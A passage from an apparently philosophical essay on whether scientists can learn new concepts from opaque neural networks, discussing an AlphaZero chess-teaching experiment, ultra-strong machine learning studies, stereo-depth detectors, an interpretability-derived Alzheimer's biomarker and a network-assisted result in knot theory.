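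Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after training.

People can explain each of these plans. They can also say what would happen if a detail changed, such as the position of the pawn, which is the ability Beisbart requires for understanding. It is harder to say what the two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces, but they admit that this description may not fully capture it. They also calculated how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

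The grandmasters therefore seem to have gained a skill more than a rule they could state, like Polanyi's cyclist, although they can give reasons for individual moves. The experiment is evidence against the third premise if grasping a rule only means being able to follow it in new cases. But the opacity argument depends on a stricter meaning, being able to state the rule, because a person can learn to imitate a system's moves without knowing how it chooses them. The experiment does not show whether the premise is true in that stricter sense.

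### Michie's standard

Donald Michie, who studied the chess endgames that grandmasters struggled to explain, proposed a standard in 1988 that asks for both a statement and an improvement in people's performance. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe its three levels:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules.
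- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

The AlphaZero experiment does not meet the highest level, because the grandmasters received no symbolic rule and nobody measured what they could have learned without AlphaZero's continuations.

Muggleton and colleagues tested a program that does produce rules. They gave 43 students a made-up chemistry problem about which reactions give off heat. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". A is a grandparent of C if A is the mother or father of some B, and B is the mother or father of C. In the chemistry version, meaningless names replaced "mother", "father" and the people.

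One group of 22 students first looked for the rule in a set of examples, and only one student found it. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules that the program had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules. They averaged 4.33, so practice with the problem cannot explain most of the first group's improvement.

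These students could not state a rule beforehand but could use it once they saw it, which the third premise rules out. But the example is an easy one, because the program, unlike a neural network, writes its results as rules, and the researchers knew the right answer from the start. The students also already had the concept of a grandparent, even if they did not recognise it when it was disguised.

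Another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues suggests that recognising a concept helps people understand its definition. They showed 78 students short logical definitions of family relationships and asked them to name each one and answer questions about it. Students who correctly named "grandparent" averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. Recognising the concept may have improved students' scores, or understanding the definition better may have helped them recognise the concept. If recognition did improve scores, rules that match no familiar concept will be harder to learn. However, students who gave a wrong name still got many answers right.

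### Seeing depth by ruling things out

Scientists have also learned about the world by inspecting networks, for example about how people see depth. Each eye gets a slightly different picture, and an object's distance determines how far its image shifts between the two. The traditional theory was that the brain finds matching features, such as the same edge in both pictures, and measures the shift. But many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond most strongly when the two eyes see different things, which no single object would normally produce.

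Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, trained a small network to tell near from far in pairs of natural images. The network was right on 99.23% of new pairs. They examined its 28 types of detector and found that most also responded to different patterns in the two eyes. These detectors supply evidence against wrong answers. For example, if a certain depth would pair a bright spot in one eye with a dark spot in the other, that depth is probably wrong.

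The researchers tested this by ablation. Removing the seven detectors that responded to similar patterns in both eyes did not reduce accuracy, while removing seven at random usually reduced it considerably. They then summarised the network's 21,254 parameters in one formula:

log L(δ) = Σ rᵢ · mᵢ(δ)

Here L(δ) is the likelihood that the true shift is δ, rᵢ is the activity of detector i, and mᵢ(δ) measures how well the detector's left-eye and right-eye patterns match when one is shifted by δ. A good match counts for the shift and a mismatch against it.

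The network also reproduced several findings that were not part of its training. Like people, it judges depth more accurately in patterns that mix dark and light dots than in patterns with only one kind. When dark and light are reversed in one eye, it responds as real neurons do.

In *Visual Perception*, a commentary on the study, Read and Cumming (2017) call this remarkable but point out that the main idea was not entirely new. They had suggested in 2007 that such neurons help the brain recognise false matches, and other researchers had since proved that detectors of this kind are best for estimating the shift. They also note that 68% of the network's detector types respond to every shift except one, compared with about 16% of real neurons. The network may therefore have learned a purer version of the method than the brain uses.

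Later tests in people have given mixed support. Suppressing unlikely depths should involve GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons. Rideaux and Welchman (2018), in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, found that GABA levels in one visual area were related to how well people combined different cues. *Mixed-polarity random-dot stereograms alter GABA and Glx concentration* reports that GABA levels differed between mixed and single-colour dots, as the network had suggested, but describes this difference as hard to interpret. *Correlated and Anticorrelated Binocular Disparity Modulate GABA+ and Glutamate/Glutamine Concentrations* found less inhibition, not more, in one part of the visual system when people saw false matches.

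### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It concerns Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model that another company, Prima Mente, trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's researchers expected it to rely mainly on the chemical marks, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance and that all nine were closely related to fragment length.

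They then built a much simpler classifier that used only 11 measurements of fragment length. They developed it on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every patient ranks above every healthy person. Similar classifiers based on the chemical marks scored only 0.55.

With 25 people, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.56 and 0.95. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the laboratories collected the samples instead of the disease, and that nobody has demonstrated a biological mechanism. A larger test was under way when the results came out. So far the result is better described as a promising hypothesis, although on its *Life Sciences* page the company calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering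 a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks).

In both the vision and Alzheimer's cases, people understood what the network had learned as soon as someone pointed it out. Doctors already study the lengths of DNA fragments to detect cancer. These cases show that networks can use familiar concepts in unexpected ways, but they do not test whether people can learn new ones.

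### Understanding the network and understanding the world

The Alzheimer's researchers know something about how their model works but don't yet know whether they can learn anything about the disease from it. Conversely, Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a model to understand the world without fully understanding the model.

Sullivan's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin lie on a board. A coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although every coin would have accepted a fairly mixed neighbourhood. It makes no difference whether a person moves the coins by hand or a computer does it using code nobody has read. To explain real cities, researchers need evidence that people there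 actually move for such reasons. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that this, not opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding.

The comparison is limited because everyone knows the basic rule of Schelling's model and only its details are hidden, whereas in a neural network the rule itself may be unknown. But Sullivan's distinction fits the Alzheimer's case well. Examining the model's internals revealed what it relies on, and only more patients and laboratory work can reduce the link uncertainty.

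Duede holds that people cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, but he thinks scientists can still make discoveries with opaque networks. In his view, opacity matters when a network's output has to justify a claim, but not when the output only suggests where to look. Martínez-Ordaz (2023), in *Scientific understanding through big data*, similarly argues that scientists can gain some understanding of the world even through essentially opaque processes.

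One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, so there probably was a connection. They then checked which measurements affected the predictions most. Three stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the "natural slope":

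natural slope = real part of (λ / μ)

where λ and μ are complex numbers that describe the knot's geometry. Their first conjecture about the slope and the signature turned out to be false in some cases, so they corrected it and proved the new version.

People learned a new concept, the natural slope, with a network's help, and they can define it in one line. Because the proof does not depend on the network, anyone can check it without knowing how the network made its predictions, but the proof also cannot show whether the network calculates anything like the natural slope.
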